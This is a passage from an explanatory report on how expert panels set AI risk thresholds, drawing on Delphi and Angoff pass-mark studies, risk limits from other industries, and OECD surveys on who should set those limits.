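A facilitator who collected only the last column would see an even split. But A and D would accept the same amount of harm and disagree only about the facts, while A and C agree about the facts and disagree about how much harm is acceptable. If good crime data showed the true figure was $150 million, D would switch to yes, but C would have no reason to.

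### What another round can settle

Further rounds can correct D's estimate, because another expert may know of data that D hasn't seen. They can also make C reconsider, since C may not have thought about small businesses bearing the losses while developers took the profits. But if C lowers the limit to $150 million because the others chose less, the panel agrees more closely and nobody can check whether the new limit is any nearer the right answer.

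Several of the methods described earlier depend on checking experts' answers against a true value. Dalkey's argument that the median is at least as accurate as half the panel assumes a true value against which to measure each expert's error. Cooke's weights reward experts whose ranges contain the known answers to test questions, but there are no known answers for how much harm is acceptable. Some philosophers think that value judgements can be true or false, but even if they are right, a facilitator has no way to score those judgements.

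**A panel that takes the median of its members' value judgements is in effect voting, so it matters who is entitled to vote.** Expertise in malware is a good reason to trust someone's estimate of how often attacks succeed, but a much weaker reason to give that person more say than a shopkeeper in how many successful attacks shopkeepers should tolerate.

Saeri and colleagues drew a similar distinction in their study of 24 AI risks. They describe disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle resolve it, and disagreement about who is responsible as largely normative. For example, experts disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power or data should be held responsible for harms that arise when several AI systems interact. The answer depends partly on how much blame people should assign to a distant cause.

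Their questionnaire made the two kinds of disagreement hard to separate. It defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but experts gave only one rating from 1 to 5. Two experts could agree that a cloud company was able to prevent a harm but disagree about whether it had a duty to, and no one could tell that from their ratings.

The severity scale also contained value judgements. It ranked a permanent authoritarian regime with a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues concede that such a regime might be closer to 100 million deaths in severity. Any scale that covers such different harms has to equate them somehow, but experts who used this one had to accept the researchers' judgement of which harms were equally severe.

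### How panels set pass marks

No published experiment shows how panels behave when they set AI thresholds. The closest tested case is setting pass marks for professional exams, where experts also decide what level of performance is good enough and a mistake can put the public at risk.

Many medical and dental schools use the Angoff method:

1. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
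2. For each question, each judge privately estimates the chance that a borderline candidate would answer it correctly.
3. The organiser averages each judge's estimates over all the questions, then averages the results over all the judges. That is the pass mark.
4. In modified versions, the judges see one another's estimates, discuss them and estimate again. They may also see how real candidates did.

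If a test had three questions and the judges put a borderline candidate's chances at 90%, 60% and 30%, the pass mark would be 60%.

The second step is factual, since candidates of a given ability do answer a question correctly some percentage of the time. The value judgement is in the first step. *Angoff anchor statements*, a critique of the method, points out that the process depends on what the judges imagine when they read a phrase like "a minimally acceptable candidate". A judge who pictures a slightly better candidate will give higher estimates throughout, which raises the pass mark even though nobody has openly argued for a stricter exam.

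### Whether two panels choose the same mark

In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025) divided 12 Malaysian dental lecturers into two panels of six, matched for experience, specialty, sex and ethnicity. Both panels had the same training and applied the Angoff method to the same final-year exam. They gave estimates in three rounds, with feedback between rounds and a discussion before the last one.

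For the 20 multiple-choice questions, one panel set an average pass mark of 49% and the other 66%. A student needed 10 correct answers to pass under the first panel's mark and 14 under the second's. The members of each panel agreed well among themselves, so either result would have looked reliable on its own. On ten short-answer questions, the panels' marks were much closer, at 52% and 57%, and the difference could be due to chance.

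The panels had different moderators, and none of the judges had set a pass mark before, so other panels might well agree more closely. Ho and colleagues describe several that did. In one study of nine licensing exams for American teachers, pairs of panels with 14 to 23 judges each set almost the same pass marks. In another, four panels gave similar estimates for two medical exams. The judges in some of these studies could see how hard real candidates had found each question, which may have made their answers more alike.

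A larger panel probably helps too. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, recommends at least 15 judges for exams with 80 or more questions, and about 30 for exams with only ten. SaferAI's ransomware panel had fewer than 15 members.

Even panels that agree can set a pass mark far from the customary one. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, report that 16 nursing professors chose pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8 for two Korean mock exams, where the traditional mark was 60%. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* notes that there is no "gold standard" for a pass mark, so no one could show that either figure is wrong.

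### When judges learn how many would fail

In 2022, a panel of 14 doctors reviewed the 320 questions of the Korean medical licensing exam, which 3,305 people had just taken. The panel voted five times, and from the second vote on, its members knew what share of candidates would pass at their current mark (Kim, Kang and Park, 2022, *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*).

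| Vote | Pass mark out of 320 | Candidates who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 206 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 200 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 199 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 198 | 4.9% |

About 390 people would have failed under the first pass mark and about 161 under the last. The judges may have realised in discussion that they had expected too much of a borderline candidate, which would be a correction of fact. They may also have been unwilling to fail so many young doctors. With only one panel, nobody can tell these two explanations apart.

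The second motive may have played a part. Before the first vote, the judges had used the Hofstee method, in which each judge states the lowest and highest acceptable pass marks and failure rates. The panel's acceptable failure rates ran from 3.4% to 11.3%. The pass mark from the first vote would have put the failure rate slightly above that range, and the later votes brought it back within the range.

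Larger studies have examined a related kind of feedback, in which judges see how real candidates performed. Margolis and Clauser (2014) studied 18 panels for American medical licensing exams. The pass mark changed significantly in all 18 after the judges saw the data, and in most, the failure rate changed enough to matter.

*Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) raises more doubt about how judges use such data. According to Ho and colleagues, judges in the experiment received either accurate or manipulated results and changed their estimates substantially in both cases. They seem to have deferred to the numbers instead of asking whether the numbers made sense. But Ho and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Novakovic in which adding performance data to a discussion barely changed the pass mark.

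### If panellists knew which models a threshold would catch

An AI panel could easily face the same situation. Suppose it chooses level 3 as the capability threshold and then learns that six of the ten leading models have already reached it, including one that its members use every day. If the members behave like the Korean doctors, they will raise the threshold to level 4, which perhaps only one model has reached, and safeguards will come later.

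Something like this has happened without a panel, when Anthropic revised the threshold that many existing models already met if read literally.

Sometimes the change would be justified. If six level 3 models had been on sale for a year and losses from extortion had hardly risen, the panel's estimate of $130 million a year would look doubtful. The same argument is weak for rare catastrophes, because a year without an attack is little evidence that the threshold was too strict.

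The panellists might also move the threshold because withdrawing popular products would be expensive and unpopular. These are legitimate concerns, and whoever sets the limit should weigh them. But if the panel silently lowers its estimate of the harm to allow for them, and the regulator then allows for them again, they are counted twice.

Knowing which models are affected could also lead a panel to make its threshold stricter. If the panel learned that the threshold caught no existing model, it might suspect that the threshold was too high. But models differ from exam candidates. A medical school can reasonably expect most of its students to be fit to practise, so a 40% failure rate suggests that something is wrong with the exam. Nobody has grounds to assume that most AI models are safe enough to release without extra safeguards. If the whole industry becomes more dangerous, a threshold that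 always catches about a tenth of models will rise too.

A facilitator could therefore record the experts' harm estimates before showing them any list of models. The experts could then revise their estimates, giving a reason for each change, and the facilitator could publish both versions. On a large enough panel, a random half could go without the list, to measure its effect. The list's format also needs care. The Center for Assessment, an American organisation that advises on testing, warns that the way organisers present outside data can greatly change its influence. A list of familiar product names would probably affect experts more than unlabelled points on a scale.

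### How other industries choose their limits

Other industries have published limits on risk for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
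| US rocket launches | Debris, toxic release and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths in one event | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths in one event | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year, acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a single tunnel accounts for less of a country's risk than a whole transport system. Scope also affected the American rocket limit. Regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of the three hazards. When they replaced these with a single limit for all three, they set it about three times as high, so the overall level of protection hardly changed.

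An AI regulator would face the same choice. If it set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on acceptable yearly risk and applied it separately to each of ten models, it would accept a total yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

Setting two limits on risk, as British nuclear power does, leaves a zone between them where operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule, a safeguard that cost $10 million and prevented $8 million of harm would probably still be required, but one that cost $500 million and prevented the same harm would not.

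Koessler and colleagues found three main ways that regulators set the numbers. One was to look at risks people already take, such as driving. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry or country, which may be why so many use one in a million per year as the acceptable risk of an individual's death. If they copied one another, the figure's popularity is weak evidence that it is right.

A few regulators weighed risks against benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, then applied that ratio to shipping. Measuring AI's benefits by revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries and let a company impose more risk on the public as its sales grew.

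None of these methods avoids value judgements. People who choose to drive may object to the same level of risk when somebody else imposes it on them. Regulators make such distinctions too. American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, and many industries have separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. One death every year and 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years both average one death a year, but it isn't a factual mistake to consider the second worse. An expert who compares only expected deaths may still think the public inconsistent for objecting more to one risk than to the other.

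In 2025, specialists from nuclear power and aviation discussed these limits with AI companies and officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, reports that some participants doubted AI could have limits like aviation's, because the systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when discussion of its thresholds began. The participants accepted that thresholds involve many value judgements, which a precise probability can conceal.

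### What AI experts say about who should decide

The OECD survey of AI experts, which a minority of those invited completed, asked directly who should set thresholds. Schuett and colleagues scored the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. Between 126 and 128 people answered these questions:

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
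| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts favored advice from universities and research institutes (1.43) more strongly than advice from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or the general public (0.66). This may be partly because about a quarter of those who reported their sector worked in academia.

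The experts had no favourite way to justify a risk threshold. They gave almost equal, lukewarm support to surveys of what experts consider acceptable (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). On average, they were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). Their preference was clearer for capability thresholds, where they most supported using models of how harm could come about (1.05).

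Schuett and colleagues give percentages mainly for respondents who had no firm view: 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, and 9.9% said they didn't know whether there should be a single limit for unacceptable risk. On average, respondents opposed a single limit (−0.67) and strongly supported separate limits for different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

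Private-sector respondents were less willing than others to derive capability thresholds from a stated level of risk, averaging −0.08 against 0.70. This fits the worry about conflicts of interest, but the comparison seems to rest on very few people. The published averages are exactly what 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others would produce.

The OECD also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. It is weak evidence of public opinion because participants had to find the OECD's AI website and log in, and they included several AI policy specialists and Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

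### Three answers to who should set the limit

Some people would leave the limit to experts, who understand what safeguards cost and what benefits a delay would lose, and who can revise a number faster than a parliament can. Professions already rely on their own experts to set pass marks. Members of the public also struggle with very small probabilities, as the survey of graduates about extinction showed. That is a reason for experts to estimate the probability, but it doesn't show that they should decide how much risk others must accept. Many experts also have a stake in where the limit is set.

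A second view is that experts should supply the estimates and leave the limit to elected governments or the regulators they appoint. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. They also point out that AI companies already make these choices implicitly each time they release a model. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, and a government can enforce the limit it sets. The objections are that governments may be slow, may want their own country's companies to win, and can't speak for people abroad who would suffer from the same attack. American and European laws already set some legal limits, but no government has published a full risk threshold for AI.

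The third view is that the people who would bear the harm should take part. In the 272-expert study, participants rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk but among the least responsible for dealing with it. Any harm from developers' decisions therefore falls largely on others. Participants in the OECD survey cautioned that affected people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That matters less if the organisers ask them only how much risk they would accept and leave the estimates to specialists. Deciding who counts as affected is harder. Small businesses could send representatives to discuss ransomware, but a pandemic would affect everyone, and whoever picked the representatives would strongly influence the result.

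For harm to the public, the most defensible way to combine these views seems to be for experts to estimate the risk, affected people to say what they would accept and why, and an elected government or its regulator to set the limit and be accountable for it. The facilitator should collect the affected people's answers separately, in case they defer to the experts, as some patients on the bowel cancer panel may have deferred to doctors.

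### Using a policy Delphi to map the disagreement

A policy Delphi suits the question of acceptable risk because it doesn't need agreement. The facilitator recruits people who are likely to disagree and asks them in the first round for possible limits and the arguments for each. In the second round, the panelists rate how desirable and practical each option is, and how important and believable they find each argument. In the third round, they see where the group has divided and explain what would change their minds.

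For the extortion example, the result might look like this:

| Limit on added harm | Main reason | What could change the supporters' minds |
|---|---|---|
| $50m a year | Small firms never agreed to bear the losses | Developers compensate victims |
| $100m a year | The harm is comparable to that from other useful technologies | Safeguards turn out to be much cheaper |
| $200m a year | The same models help firms defend themselves | Data show that defenders gain little |

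The last two rows contain factual claims, which the regulator could test directly or pass to a conventional Delphi panel. The first row suggests requiring developers to compensate victims, which might lead some supporters of the strictest limit to accept a looser one. Averaging the three numbers would not have revealed this option.

The table still leaves the limit undecided. It can also make a position with one supporter look as strong as one with 30, so the facilitator should publish how many people hold each view and which groups they come from. The facilitator has as much power here as in any other Delphi, because an option left off the second questionnaire gets no ratings. Letting panellists add options in every round would make such omissions less likely, though it would also make the form longer and probably lead a few more people to drop out.
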